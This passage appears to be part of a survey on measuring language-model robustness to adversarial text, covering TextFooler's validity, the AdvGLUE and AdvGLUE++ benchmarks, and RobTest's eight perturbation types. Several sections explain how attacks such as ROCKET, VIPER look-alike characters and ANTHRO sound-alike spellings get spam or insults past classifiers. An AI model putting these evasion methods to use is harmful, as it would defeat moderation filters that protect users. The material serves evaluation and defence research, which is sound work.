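| TextFooler's search | 91.1% | 10.6% | 77.0 | 27.1 |
| Genetic search | 95.0% | 12.0% | 3,225.7 | 4,431.6 |

The genetic search succeeded more often than TextFooler's under both sets of constraints, but it used more than 40 times as many queries. TextFooler's higher published rates had come from its looser constraints. The genetic search's lead is small, and the same paper elsewhere reports a success rate of 86.6% for TextFooler on this dataset, so details of the set-up can matter as much as the choice of search.

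In a broader check, Yoo and colleagues compared a genetic search with a ranking method like TextFooler's on two sets of reviews, using three sources of substitute words for each. The genetic search did better against BERT in five of the six comparisons. The exception was Yelp with substitutes from HowNet, where the genetic search succeeded on 89.3% of reviews and the ranking method on 91.9%. On Yelp, a simple greedy search that reconsiders every position after each swap beat the genetic search with all three sources.

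In the table above, changing the search moved the success rate by at most 4 points, while changing the constraints moved it by more than 80. The success rate therefore depends on the search and the leniency of the constraints as well as the model, and 91.1% on its own is little evidence of how robust BERT is. Comparing two models fairly requires the same search and constraints for both. Even then, lenient constraints can favour the worse model. If an attack changes "powerful" to "pompous", a model that is sensitive to the difference may change its label and lose a point, while a model that is insensitive to the word keeps its score.

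TextFooler's code also made its sentence check more lenient than the thresholds suggest. Hauser and colleagues found that it compared each new version with the previous version instead of the original text, so the text could drift further from the original with each step and still pass. The pseudocode in Jin and colleagues' paper makes the same comparison, although their description refers to the original text. When Hauser and colleagues corrected the check without changing the thresholds, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 84.99% to 24.95% on AG News, a dataset of news articles sorted by topic, and from 90.47% to 49.22% on Yelp.

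### Estimates from 4% to 86%

Hauser and colleagues then estimated how many successful attacks were valid. They studied TextFooler and three other word-substitution attacks: PWWS, which takes synonyms from WordNet, and BERT-Attack and BAE, which use BERT to suggest words that fit the context. They collected 100 swaps from each attack and showed Mechanical Turk workers the surrounding words before and after each change. Five workers rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, that the swap preserved the fragment's meaning. A swap counted as valid if its average rating was at least 5, "somewhat agree". Only 24% of TextFooler's swaps were valid by this standard.

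Most attacks need several swaps, and Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every swap is. If q is the share of valid swaps and p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words, then

share of valid attacks ≈ p(1) × q + p(2) × q² + p(3) × q³ + …

With q at 0.24, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid, one that changes two has 5.8%, and one that changes three has 1.4%. Weighting these chances by how many words TextFooler's successful attacks changed gives an estimate that about 4% of them were valid. Across all four attack methods, Hauser and colleagues estimate that 96% to 99% of successful attacks were invalid. The formula treats word swaps as independent, which they aren't. Hauser and colleagues think this makes the estimated share of valid attacks too high, because a reader who sees several changes at once is less likely to say that the meaning survived.

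*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a much larger survey, with 378 participants, nine attacks and over 3,000 texts of up to 50 words from three sets of reviews. Participants saw altered and unaltered texts one at a time, labelled each as positive or negative, and said whether they thought a computer had altered it. They gave the correct label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the unaltered ones. Because people disagree with the official label of some unaltered reviews too, the alterations account for only about 17 points of the 28% error rate on altered texts.

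The table sets the two studies side by side for the four attacks that both covered.

| | Hauser and colleagues: valid swaps | Hauser and colleagues: valid attacks | Dyrmishi and colleagues: correct label | Dyrmishi and colleagues: suspected as altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | about 4% | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| PWWS | 13% | slightly under 4% | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | under 2% | 71.1% | 63.9% |
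| BAE | 3% | about 1% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Unaltered texts | – | – | 88.8% | 21.4% |

The attacks rank in the same order in both studies, with TextFooler best and BAE worst, but the estimated shares of valid attacks differ enormously. The researchers used different criteria. Hauser and colleagues required every swap to preserve meaning, even when the swapped word had no bearing on the label. Dyrmishi and colleagues checked only whether readers still chose the right label, which they did almost as often for reviews altered by TextFooler as for untouched reviews.

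In a test of sentiment classification, the model makes a mistake only if it gives the wrong label, so the first study does not show that BERT answered correctly in 96% of TextFooler's successes. The second study may overestimate the share of valid attacks, because a reader can often infer a review's sentiment from the words that the attack left alone, even if the changed words now suggest the opposite. Chen and colleagues' annotators accepted 20.0% of the synonym-substitution samples, which lies between the two estimates. RobTest later used such annotations to discount invalid samples.

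BAE's result of 55.4% is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. BAE proposes words that fit the sentence, but a word that fits can still reverse the meaning, as when "bad" replaces "good" in "the acting was good". A newer approach uses a large language model to generate the replacements. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that both people and GPT-4 rated the resulting examples well above those from earlier attacks.

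### When a noticeable change is a fair test

Participants in a survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues suspected 60.33% of all the altered texts. The researchers consider this a serious weakness in the attacks, because a phishing email or fake news story has to convince a person after it has passed the filter. But they add that the right criteria depend on the attacker and the target. Morris and colleagues describe someone who alters an illegally copied PDF so that software won't recognise it. The people who download it know it has been altered and don't mind.

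Suspicion matters even less to someone who wants to know how a model copes with ordinary customers. People write clumsy, ungrammatical reviews, and a model should still be able to tell whether they were satisfied. Of the four constraints, only semantics bears directly on whether the original label still holds, and even then there are exceptions. If the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's, changing "why" to "wherefore" preserves the meaning but can change the correct label. A sample can break the other three constraints and still reveal a real error. Chen and colleagues took this position when they designed RobTest.

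Much of what looks like a failure to understand synonyms under TextFooler's attacks is probably unfamiliarity with rare words. Hauser and colleagues found that the words TextFooler replaced in Yelp reviews occurred a median of 4,240 times in the training data, while their replacements occurred a median of 19 times. When they trained BERT on extra copies of the reviews with randomly chosen substitutes, TextFooler's success rate on Yelp fell from 90.47% to 29.79%. Unfamiliarity with rare words is worth measuring if customers use them, but a tester could measure it more directly by choosing rare words whose meaning is beyond dispute.

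Suspicion is still a useful warning, because readers tend to suspect texts they find hard to understand. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants thought a computer had altered 86.8% of the adversarial samples whose meaning they rated least clear, and 25.5% of those they rated clearest. Participants found texts with more altered words less clear and more suspicious. However, the share of altered words, which ranged up to 40%, had no detectable effect on whether they chose the correct label. Limiting the number of changes would therefore have made these reviews clearer without making their labels more reliable.

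## Adversarial GLUE: a fixed test set filtered by people

In the studies of TextFooler, people judged the altered texts only after the attack's success rates had been measured. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, had people check the texts before using them to score models. They ran a range of attacks once, discarded the samples that annotators found wrong or unclear, and turned the rest into a benchmark called AdvGLUE, which tests every model on the same items.

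### Tasks, attacks and surrogate models

GLUE is a widely used collection of English language tasks, and AdvGLUE covers five of them. In SST-2, a model labels a sentence from a film review as positive or negative. In QQP, it judges whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. In MNLI and RTE, it judges whether one sentence follows from another, with three possible labels in MNLI and two in RTE. In QNLI, it judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. AdvGLUE has no training data, so developers train a model on GLUE data and compare its scores on the two benchmarks.

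Wang and colleagues used 14 methods.

| Level | Methods | Test items |
|---|---|---|
| Word | TextBugger (typing errors), TextFooler, BERT-Attack, SememePSO (substitutes from HowNet), CompAttack (a mixture of these changes) | 2,546 |
| Sentence | SCPN and T3 (changes guided by sentence structure), AdvFever (rewriting by template), StressTest (adding "and true is true"), CheckList (adding random links and user names) | 1,685 |
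| Human-written | CheckList (negation and the order of events), StressTest (reasoning about numbers), ANLI (sentences that people wrote to fool a model), AdvSQuAD (sentences that look like an answer but aren't) | 747 |

Most of the automatic methods need a model to attack while they search. Wang and colleagues used three such surrogate models: BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models, all trained on GLUE. The source texts came from GLUE's development sets, the labelled examples that developers use to check a model during training. In one QNLI item, splitting "huge" into "hu ge" made all three surrogates answer incorrectly.

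### What the filters removed

Wang and colleagues first dropped every sample that fooled the model it was aimed at but not the other two. They also dropped word-level samples that changed more than 15% of the words, and kept only the sentence-level samples that an automatic measure scored as most similar to the originals.

Workers on Mechanical Turk checked the rest. For each task, 100 workers practised on 20 ordinary GLUE examples and saw the correct answer after each one. Those who got at least 85% right qualified, and their number ranged from 33 for MNLI to 70 for SST-2. Five qualified workers labelled each altered text, which was kept if at least four of them chose the original label.

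The table shows, in per cent, what happened to the word-level samples for SST-2. The last column gives the share of reviewed samples that the workers rejected.

| Attack | Did not fool all three models | Changed too many words | Workers disagreed | Workers chose another label | Kept | Rejected among those read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 64.9 | 22.4 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 22 |
| CompAttack | 53.6 | 19.9 | 9.9 | 3.2 | 13.4 | 50 |
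| BERT-Attack | 66.9 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 10.2 | 52 |
| TextFooler | 63.6 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 5.4 | 9.4 | 63 |
| SememePSO | 58.9 | 14.7 | 10.5 | 6.7 | 9.3 | 65 |

Across the five tasks, the filters removed 90% to 95% of the word-level samples and 89% to 97% of the samples from the two paraphrasing methods, SCPN and T3. AdvFever seldom fooled the models, and none of its samples for QNLI or QQP passed the filters.

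Wang and colleagues' breakdown of these results doesn't support their summary that around 90% of the samples changed the meaning or misled annotators. Most of the discarded samples never reached an annotator, and a typing error that fools BERT but not RoBERTa can still be valid. The annotators rejected only 10% to 14% of all word-level samples, but they rejected 53% of those they read for SST-2 and 71% for MNLI, so the human check was still necessary. TextBugger's typing errors had the lowest rejection rate on all five tasks.

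Requiring samples to fool all three models may even have raised the share of invalid samples that reached the workers. If a swap reverses a sentence's meaning, three good models will all change their answer, so the sample passes this filter.

Some doubtful items probably remain. About 35% of the test set skipped this human check, because Wang and colleagues considered the irrelevant additions and the human-written items already valid. Even one of the word-level examples they print is questionable. SememePSO changed "influenced" to "infected" in "What people who you've never met have influenced your life the most?", and the benchmark still counts the result as equivalent to a question about influence. Readers may have taken "infected" for a mistake, but a model that interprets the word literally is marked wrong.

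Wang and colleagues also report human accuracy on the final set, which averages between 85% and 92% depending on the task. They calculated it by comparing the answer of one of the five workers, chosen at random, with the majority answer. Items were kept only if at least four of the five workers agreed, so the expected accuracy could hardly fall below 80%. The reported accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well a new reader would do on the set.

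### The gap between clean and adversarial accuracy

Every model that Wang and colleagues tested did far worse on AdvGLUE than on GLUE. The table gives the average score, in per cent, for the large version of each model, with a separate column for each of three kinds of item.

| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE | Typing errors | Irrelevant additions | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 | 32.0 | 24.2 | 13.5 |
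| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 | 45.1 | 33.3 | 26.9 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 | 57.2 | 41.9 | 16.6 |
| T5 | 90.4 | 56.8 | 67.9 | 42.2 | 17.1 |
| ALBERT | 91.9 | 59.2 | 67.6 | 49.1 | 26.9 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 | 74.9 | 47.2 | 22.8 |

Training methods designed to improve robustness helped little. One of them, SMART, raised RoBERTa's score from 50.2% to 53.7% but lowered BERT's from 33.7% to 30.3%.

BERT scored below random guessing on every task because Wang and colleagues chose items that had already fooled surrogate models. Suppose an attack makes 1,000 typing errors and 100 of them fool the surrogates. A similar model will score close to zero on a test set containing only those 100, even though it withstands 90% of the errors. An AdvGLUE score therefore measures accuracy on a selection of hard items, not the share of typing errors or synonym swaps that a model will withstand in use.

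### A fixed set compared with fresh attacks

The main advantage of a fixed set is that people need to check it only once. When a tester runs TextFooler afresh on two models, it produces different altered texts for each, and one set may contain more invalid samples than the other. With AdvGLUE, any remaining label errors are the same for every model. A fixed set also takes only one query per item and needs only the model's answers. TextFooler needs many queries per text, as well as confidence scores, which the owners of commercial models may not provide.

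The drawback is that the items target the weaknesses of BERT and RoBERTa. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the concern that a model could top the leaderboard just by making different errors from the surrogates. They reply that the items also fool other kinds of model, such as ELECTRA, which was trained differently and scored lower than RoBERTa. But T5, ALBERT and DeBERTa all scored higher than RoBERTa. They may be more robust or may just have different weaknesses, and scores on a fixed test set can't show which. A new attack on DeBERTa would search for DeBERTa's own weaknesses.

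Fixed items can also leak into training data. Wang and colleagues kept the test set hidden and had developers upload their models for scoring, but they published a development set of 738 items. The hidden test set also reuses public text. Its word-level items are GLUE sentences with at most 15% of the words changed, and the original sentences were already public with their labels. Many of its human-written items came from published datasets. A model trained on much of the web may have seen the original sentence and its answer.

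### AdvGLUE++ and the GPT models

By 2023 the surrogate models were out of date. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, tested both on AdvGLUE with three different instructions. With the best instruction for each, GPT-4 scored 78.4% and GPT-3.5 67.4%, compared with 65.8% for the best model on the AdvGLUE leaderboard. Warning the models that someone might have tampered with the text made little difference.

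GPT-4 scored 88.3% on the unaltered versions of the same texts, so more than half of its errors on AdvGLUE can't be attributed to the attacks. On the Quora questions, with the simplest instruction, it scored slightly higher on the altered texts (92.2%) than on the originals (91.9%), so the changes that had fooled BERT apparently didn't make this task harder for GPT-4. Some of the remaining errors were due to format. For example, GPT-4 sometimes called a review "neutral", which wasn't a permitted answer.

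*DecodingTrust* then introduced AdvGLUE++, a set of word-level samples for the same five tasks. The surrogates were three open chat models: Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna. AdvGLUE had used four of the five attacks, and the fifth, SemAttack, was newer. Both GPT models did much worse on the new samples, as these accuracies show.

| Samples | GPT-4, all tasks | GPT-4, QQP | GPT-3.5, all tasks | GPT-3.5, QQP |
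|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGLUE | 78.2% | 92.2% | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| AdvGLUE++ from Alpaca | 55.6% | 23.1% | 49.2% | 24.6% |
| AdvGLUE++ from Vicuna | 59.0% | 68.8% | 50.4% | 70.6% |
| AdvGLUE++ from StableVicuna | 63.3% | 51.0% | 59.7% | 56.4% |

GPT-4 may still be vulnerable to strong attacks, as *DecodingTrust* concludes, but some of the results look like label errors, and the section that introduces AdvGLUE++ describes no annotators. QQP has two labels, so a model that guessed at random would be right about half the time. GPT-4 was right on only 23.1% of the samples generated by attacking Alpaca. Either it shares a remarkable number of Alpaca's particular mistakes, or many of the word swaps changed what the questions meant and GPT-4 answered the changed questions correctly. AdvGLUE's workers rejected about two thirds of the word-level QQP samples they read.

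The results for individual attacks are mostly consistent with this. On the samples from Alpaca, TextBugger's typing errors fooled GPT-4 28.1% of the time and BERT-Attack's word substitutions 52.3%. TextBugger was also the least successful attack on the samples from Vicuna, but not on those from StableVicuna. AdvGLUE's workers had rejected samples with typing errors least often, so GPT-4's failures on them are better evidence of real mistakes than its failures on word substitutions.

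### Compressed models that seem more robust

AdvGLUE++ has remained in use. In *Decomposed Trust*, Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) used three of its tasks to test compressed versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen-2.5, two families of open models. The compression methods replace each large table of a model's weights with two smaller ones. The study measured robustness as the drop in accuracy from GLUE to AdvGLUE++, in percentage points.

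| Model | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B | 18.8 | 37.5 | 6.8 |
| the same, heavily compressed | −3.5 | 1.6 | 13.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 21.9 | 63.4 | 23.7 |
| the same, compressed | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 |

Asante and colleagues conclude that compression generally improves robustness. They suggest that it removes the parts of the weight tables that make a model oversensitive to small changes in its input. However, they report only the drops in accuracy, not the clean accuracies. A model that labels every review "positive" keeps the same accuracy when someone alters the reviews, provided that the mix of labels stays the same. Compression may have reduced the drops in a similar way. At a milder setting than the one in the table, it reduced the LLaMA model's accuracy on simple moral judgements from 52.9% to 12.8%, so the model's accuracy on ordinary GLUE texts may well have fallen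 too.

The uncompressed Qwen model's accuracy fell by 63.4 points on QQP, the task on which GPT-4 also did so badly. Since its clean accuracy can't have been above 100%, its accuracy on the altered questions was at most 36.6%, again well below what guessing would achieve.

### Scores in 2026

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, August 2026) reports results for 121 models and averages AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ into one score for adversarial robustness. Gemini 3 scored 77.2, GPT-5 71.6, Grok 4 70.3 and Claude-4.5 61.6. The twenty models with the best overall results scored between 61.6 and 77.2 for robustness. Claude-4.5 scored slightly lower than its predecessor Claude-3.5 (62.7) and lower than Qwen3.5-9B (66.1), a far smaller model.

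Scores have risen little since 2023. Averaging GPT-4's results on AdvGLUE and the three parts of AdvGLUE++ in the same way gives about 69, three points below GPT-5. The comparison is rough because the instructions and the exact choice of items may differ. But models improved greatly at other language tasks in those years, so the small gain here suggests that many of the remaining "errors" are items with a wrong or disputable label. If so, a more capable model gains little, and may even lose points by reading the altered text more carefully.

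The two sets have been in circulation long enough that models may have seen the items in training, which would raise their scores. The scores are too low for models to have memorised most of the expected answers, but some models may have gained a few points this way. A few points matter because the top twenty models are less than 16 points apart.

A very low score can have other causes. Deniz and colleagues report that one model's score fell from 56.9 to 2.6 after developers trained it on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They attribute the drop to a form of training that makes a model overconfident and brittle. They also show that the model's internal representations of 50 altered texts changed almost completely. This is evidence that the training altered the model, but not that it made the model easier to fool. Random guessing would score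 between 33% and 50% on these tasks. A model that always gave a label could score 2.6 only by picking the wrong one almost every time, which on a two-label task is as hard as picking the right one. More likely, most of the model's responses contained no usable answer. The tests cut off every response at 2,048 tokens (word fragments), and a model that reasons at length can reach that limit before it gives a label.

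A tester could check for the suspected label errors at modest cost by asking new annotators to label the items that both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 get wrong, without showing them the official answers. If the annotators mostly agree with the models' answers, the two sets are of little further use for measuring models this strong.

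## RobTest: eight kinds of change and a generator for each

RobTest (Chen et al., Findings of ACL 2023) generates new altered texts for each model, whereas AdvGLUE tests every model on the same ones. RobTest covers eight kinds of change, or dimensions, from typing errors to rearranged sentences, and reports a separate score for each.

Which dimensions to include depends on the purpose of the test. A company that wants to measure how careless typing affects a model needs different samples from one that expects people to try to get insults past a filter. Several of RobTest's designers had argued in 2022 that researchers were confusing such aims.

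### Four purposes for adversarial samples

Chen and colleagues (2022) distinguish four purposes for adversarial samples. Security researchers use them to find out what an attacker could do to a model in use. Evaluators use them to measure how a model handles texts unlike its training data, such as the varied writing of real users. The samples can also help explain a model's decisions, and developers can add them to the training data to make a model more accurate or more robust.

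What makes a good sample depends on its purpose. Training samples should be high quality, so it makes sense to keep the changes small. Someone trying to post an insult only needs it to get past the filter and be understood by readers. That person can see whether the post appears, but not the filter's confidence scores, and probably knows nothing about NLP. For such an attacker, Chen and colleagues therefore rank fooling the filter, preserving the malicious meaning and using few queries above small changes and good grammar.

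They complain that most papers claim to expose security risks but attack models that nobody has much reason to attack, such as classifiers of film reviews, with methods that no ordinary attacker would use. One of their examples is an obscene sentence about a toaster. PWWS, which takes synonyms from WordNet, changed "toaster" to "wassailer" and "place" to "topographic", leaving the sentence close to nonsense. An attack in the style of real users split the swear word with a space and added "!!!peace peace peace" at the end, which is easy to notice but leaves the sentence understandable.

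To test the argument, they built a simple attack called ROCKET. It inserts spaces or stray characters; deletes, swaps or substitutes letters; and adds distracting words. They ran it and several established attacks on BERT classifiers, giving every attack access only to the predicted labels. The table shows success rates and numbers of queries on a dataset of hateful tweets, along with annotators' ratings of how well toxic texts kept their malicious meaning.

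| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Meaning preserved (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 78.5 | 0.87 |
| PWWS | 9.9% | 107.2 | 0.94 |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8% | 139.1 | 0.35 |
| DeepWordBug, higher setting | 85.4% | 21.7 | 1.03 |
| ROCKET | 72.4% | 18.5 | 1.98 |

DeepWordBug fooled the classifier more often than ROCKET did, but it also damaged the meaning of the text far more. No attack on spam filters succeeded more than 6.5% of the time on either of two email collections. Crude, visible changes are therefore enough to defeat some classifiers but not others, though the experiments covered only one type of model.

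In 2022, Chen and colleagues criticised synonym substitution as a security test because real attackers may never use it. They still included it in RobTest a year later because well-made samples can measure how a model handles unfamiliar wording.

### Should readers be able to notice the change?

Many researchers hold that a proper adversarial sample must go unnoticed. Zhang and colleagues argued in their 2019 survey that samples with invalid words or bad grammar would seldom succeed against a real system, because people easily spot such errors and grammar checkers catch them. They accepted visible errors only in samples meant to make a model more robust. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) also calls it "necessary" for attacks to be imperceptible, but *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) acknowledges that imperceptibility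 is hard to measure in text.

The word can also mean two different things. Morris separates attacks that try to keep a text looking the same from attacks that try to keep its meaning the same. Replacing a Latin "a" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter preserves the text's appearance. Replacing a word with a good synonym preserves the meaning, but any reader who compares the texts will see the change.

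Experiments support the case for hiding changes, at least when the target has some protection. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, ran successful attacks through the proofreading program LanguageTool, which filtered out 87.4% of DeepWordBug's samples but only 7.3% of TextFooler's. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, fooled BERT on 50% to 68% of the texts in three datasets of abusive comments, using a version of DeepWordBug that swaps in look-alike characters. The attack succeeded on only 1% to 6% when software first converted accented and look-alike characters back to ordinary letters.

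Le and colleagues conclude that an attack must pass for human writing, particularly if someone wants to post many altered messages without a moderator noticing. Chen and colleagues concede that fluency matters for spam and fake news, and give it lower priority only where it conflicts with the attacker's main goals.

A test of ordinary use can still include visible errors. If a spelling corrector will protect the model in use, the tester can also run it during the test. RobTest drops the requirement that changes be imperceptible because its samples are meant to simulate real inputs, which contain obvious mistakes.

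### Three criteria and eight dimensions

Chen and colleagues chose the dimensions and generators by three criteria. The changes should resemble common inputs from real users or attackers. Each method should represent a family of attacks that researchers have long studied. The set should also test a variety of abilities.

The table lists the result, with one altered version of the sentence "I watch a smart, sweet and playful romantic comedy." The sentence and its versions come from the RobTest paper.

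| Dimension | Where the change comes from | Altered sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | random edits to single letters | I watch a smart, swet adn playful romantic comedy. |
| Glyph | look-alike characters | I watch a ŝmârt, sweet and playful romaňtîĉ comedy. |
| Phonetic | spellings that sound alike | I wotch a smart, sweet and playful romentic comedy. |
| Synonym | WordNet and HowNet | I watch a smart, sweet and naughty romantic comedy. |
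| Contextual | a masked language model | We watch a smart, sweet and playful romantic teleplay. |
| Inflection | other grammatical forms of a word | I watched a smart, sweet and playful romantic comedies. |
| Syntax | a paraphrasing model | In my eyes will be a witty, sweet romantic comedy. |
| Distraction | irrelevant text at the end | I watch a smart, sweet and playful romantic comedy. True is not False. |

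The generators for the first six dimensions all pick a word, replace it with an altered version, and repeat until they have changed as much of the text as the tester asked for. The tester can also have them start with the words that most affect the evaluated model's output. The syntax and distraction generators work on the whole sentence.

### Changes to characters

The typo generator picks at random whether to delete, insert, replace, swap or repeat a letter. In the example, "sweet" has lost an "e" and two letters of "and" have changed places. The model has to recognise a word from its remaining letters and its context. This is harder for a language model than for a person because the model reads text as tokens, and a single wrong letter can break a familiar word into unfamiliar fragments.

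Random edits only approximate how people type. Le and colleagues point out that TextBugger, one of the attacks RobTest's typo dimension draws on, makes similar edits that can turn "dumb" into "dub", a different word. They also checked how many of TextBugger's altered spellings people use. For five common swear words, 51.6% of the spellings appeared in comments by at least 50 Reddit users, but for a list of over 3,000 offensive words, only 7.1% appeared in 34 million comments on news sites.

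For the glyph dimension, RobTest draws on VIPER, an attack from *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (Eger, Şahin and colleagues, 2019) designed to imitate spellings such as "n00b". The toolkit from THUNLP includes the original VIPER code. VIPER goes through a text one character at a time and replaces each with a fixed probability. At a probability of 0.2, it would change about 8 of the 41 letters in the sentence about the comedy. It picks each replacement from up to 20 similar characters.

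Eger and colleagues compared three ways of finding similar characters:

- Comparing small pictures of the characters, 24 by 24 pixels each. This can confuse different letters, such as "h" and "b".
- Searching the official Unicode descriptions for variants of the same letter. This might turn "a" into "à".
- Using a hand-made list with one accented version of each English letter. The accents in RobTest's example resemble this list.

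They then had six people reconstruct the original sentences from altered ones. Even at a replacement probability of 80%, people recovered at least 93% of the characters on average with every method. With the hand-made list, they reconstructed 75% of the sentences perfectly, about the same as the 72.5% they got when copying unaltered sentences. Language models' performance fell by up to 82% on some tasks. People identify letters by their shape, while most models treat "a" and "â" as unrelated symbols unless they have learned otherwise in training.

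The phonetic generator replaces letters but keeps the sound of the word. For this dimension, Chen and colleagues cite ANTHRO, an attack that Le and colleagues built from misspellings people had written. They collected over 18 million sentences from nine datasets, including hate speech and sensitive search queries, because people often disguise words in such texts. They then grouped the words by sound, using an extended version of Soundex, a system for indexing surnames.

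Soundex keeps a word's first letter, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, with the same digit for similar sounds. "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. Le and colleagues' version also treats "0" as "o" and "@" as "a", and can keep more than one letter at the start. When it keeps two, "democrats" and "demokRATs" both become DE5263.

ANTHRO finds altered spellings of a word by looking up every collected word with the same code and discarding those more than a set number of edits from the original. "Dirty" and "dirrrty" share a code but are two edits apart, so the limit must be at least two to allow the pair. In their attacks, Le and colleagues set the limit to one and required the first two letters to match. These settings allow "romentic" for "romantic" but not "wotch" for "watch", because the second letter differs. RobTest's "wotch" example must therefore come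 from looser settings or a different rule.

ANTHRO's spellings were more common in real use than TextBugger's, with 82.4% of ANTHRO's meeting the Reddit test and 55.7% appearing in the news comments. Some advantage was inevitable because ANTHRO takes its spellings from human writing. This dimension tests whether a model can connect a spelling to the word it sounds like, as a reader does with "republikan".

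### Changes to words

The synonym generator looks up words in two databases. WordNet groups words that share a meaning, and HowNet describes each word with a small set of basic concepts, so words with matching descriptions can replace each other. This dimension tests whether a model recognises the same opinion when it is expressed in different words.

Replacing a word with a synonym from a database can change a sentence's meaning, because the database entries don't depend on the surrounding words. "Playful" and "naughty" may be close in meaning when they describe a puppy, but in RobTest's own example the swap turns a "playful" romantic comedy into a "naughty" one, which is a different kind of film. Both versions still sound broadly favourable, so the original label probably holds, but in other sentences such a swap could change it.

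The contextual generator hides a word and, like BERT-Attack and BAE, uses a masked language model (one trained to fill gaps) to suggest replacements based on the surrounding words. These replacements may change the meaning, for example by swapping "I" and "we" or "comedy" and "teleplay".

These swaps don't change the correct label in a sentiment test because the words of praise, "smart, sweet and playful", are still there. If the task were to sort films by genre, losing "comedy" could make the original label wrong. This dimension tests whether a model can ignore changes to details that don't matter for the task.

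The inflection generator changes a word's grammatical form, such as "watch" to "watched" or "comedy" to "comedies". The result can be ungrammatical, as in "a … romantic comedies", but readers will still understand it easily. A model should recognise a word even in a form that doesn't fit the sentence. Chen and colleagues take this dimension from work by Tan and colleagues (2020) on linguistic discrimination. Learners of English and speakers of some dialects often use non-standard endings, and a model that misinterprets them will work less well for those people.

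### Changes to sentences

The syntax generator uses a paraphrasing model that tries to rewrite a sentence in a given grammatical structure. This tests whether the model under test recognises the same content when it is arranged differently, such as in a sentence that opens with a phrase like "In my eyes". AdvGLUE used a similar method called SCPN.

Of the eight examples in the table, the paraphrase differs most from the original. The paraphraser changed "smart" to "witty", dropped "playful" and left the verb without a proper subject. A model might misclassify the new sentence because it has trouble with unusual word order, or just because the sentence is badly written. Replacing a word with a synonym from a database at least leaves the rest of the sentence intact.

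The distraction generator keeps the whole original and adds irrelevant text at the end, such as "True is not False". A model passes if it bases its answer on the relevant part. This example is about as neutral as an addition can be, and attackers have more effective options. *On The Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* (2022) describes earlier attacks by Gröndahl and colleagues that removed all the spaces from a text, added the word "love", or did both, which worked best.

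In ROCKET, the attacker chooses distracting words to suit the task. For example, to get spam past a filter, the attacker collects real emails and uses word counts to find words that are relatively more common in legitimate ones. The attacker then adds some of these words to the beginning or end of the spam, choosing ones that won't interfere with its message. These words push the classifier towards the answer the attacker wants, whereas a neutral sentence only distracts it. A good score against neutral additions is therefore weak evidence that a filter would withstand an attacker who had studied it.

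### Ordinary users and attackers

RobTest tags a dimension as "general" if the change is likely to come mainly from ordinary users and "malicious" if it is likely to come mainly from attackers. The synonym, contextual, inflection and syntax dimensions are general, and distraction is malicious. The three character-level dimensions have both tags, because people misspell words by accident as well as to evade filters.

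RobTest runs each of the three character-level dimensions in a general and a malicious version. In the general version, the generator may change only one character in any word, so "playful" might become "playfull". In the malicious version, it may change several, as in "plyafull". The other five dimensions have one version each, which gives 3 × 2 + 5 = 11 test conditions.

The distinction helps testers choose conditions. A company that analyses customer surveys can concentrate on the general ones, while one that moderates comments needs both. But some of the tags are questionable, since few people type "ŝmârt" by accident. When Le and colleagues checked VIPER's altered spellings of the five swear words, only 1 of 31 met the Reddit test. Of about 19,000 spellings of the longer list of offensive words, 25 appeared in the news comments. People have more reason to disguise offensive words than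 ordinary ones, so "ŝmârt" is probably rarer still. Limiting the generator to one character per word makes the text easier to read but doesn't make the error more likely.

The decision to treat rewording as general is also out of date. In 2022, Chen and colleagues thought attackers were unlikely to paraphrase whole sentences, because doing so would require a paraphrasing model. Anyone can now do it with a chatbot. A tester who expects determined attackers should include the synonym, contextual and syntax dimensions too.

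### What the list leaves out

Chen and colleagues restrict the list to changes that make sense for many tasks and leave task-specific ones to later work. They tested RoBERTa on classifying the sentiment of film reviews, the topics of news articles and the toxicity of online comments, all in English. The results provide little evidence about longer outputs such as summaries, where there is no single label to preserve.

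RobTest's requirement that the right answer stay the same explains some of its gaps. Negation doesn't fit because adding "not" to a review usually reverses its label. Changing a person's name doesn't affect the label of most reviews, but it can change the answer when the task is to identify who did something. CheckList can test both kinds of change because a person writes its tests for a particular task and can specify when the answer should change. RobTest needs less work from the tester, but a model could do well in all eight dimensions and still misread negated sentences such as "I can't say I like the food".

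RobTest has no dimension for dialect, although many differences between dialects preserve the meaning and would suit its rules. Only inflection covers any of them, and changing word endings can't imitate a dialect's vocabulary or word order. RobTest also has no dimension for length. Film-review sentences of about 20 words can't show whether a model overlooks a complaint in the middle of a long letter, and adding one irrelevant sentence at the end is a poor substitute for testing on long text.

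Other languages would need new generators as well as new data. Soundex follows English spelling, and many languages that use the Latin alphabet normally include accented letters. In French, adding or removing an accent can produce a different word. Researchers have built separate look-alike and sound-alike attacks for Chinese.

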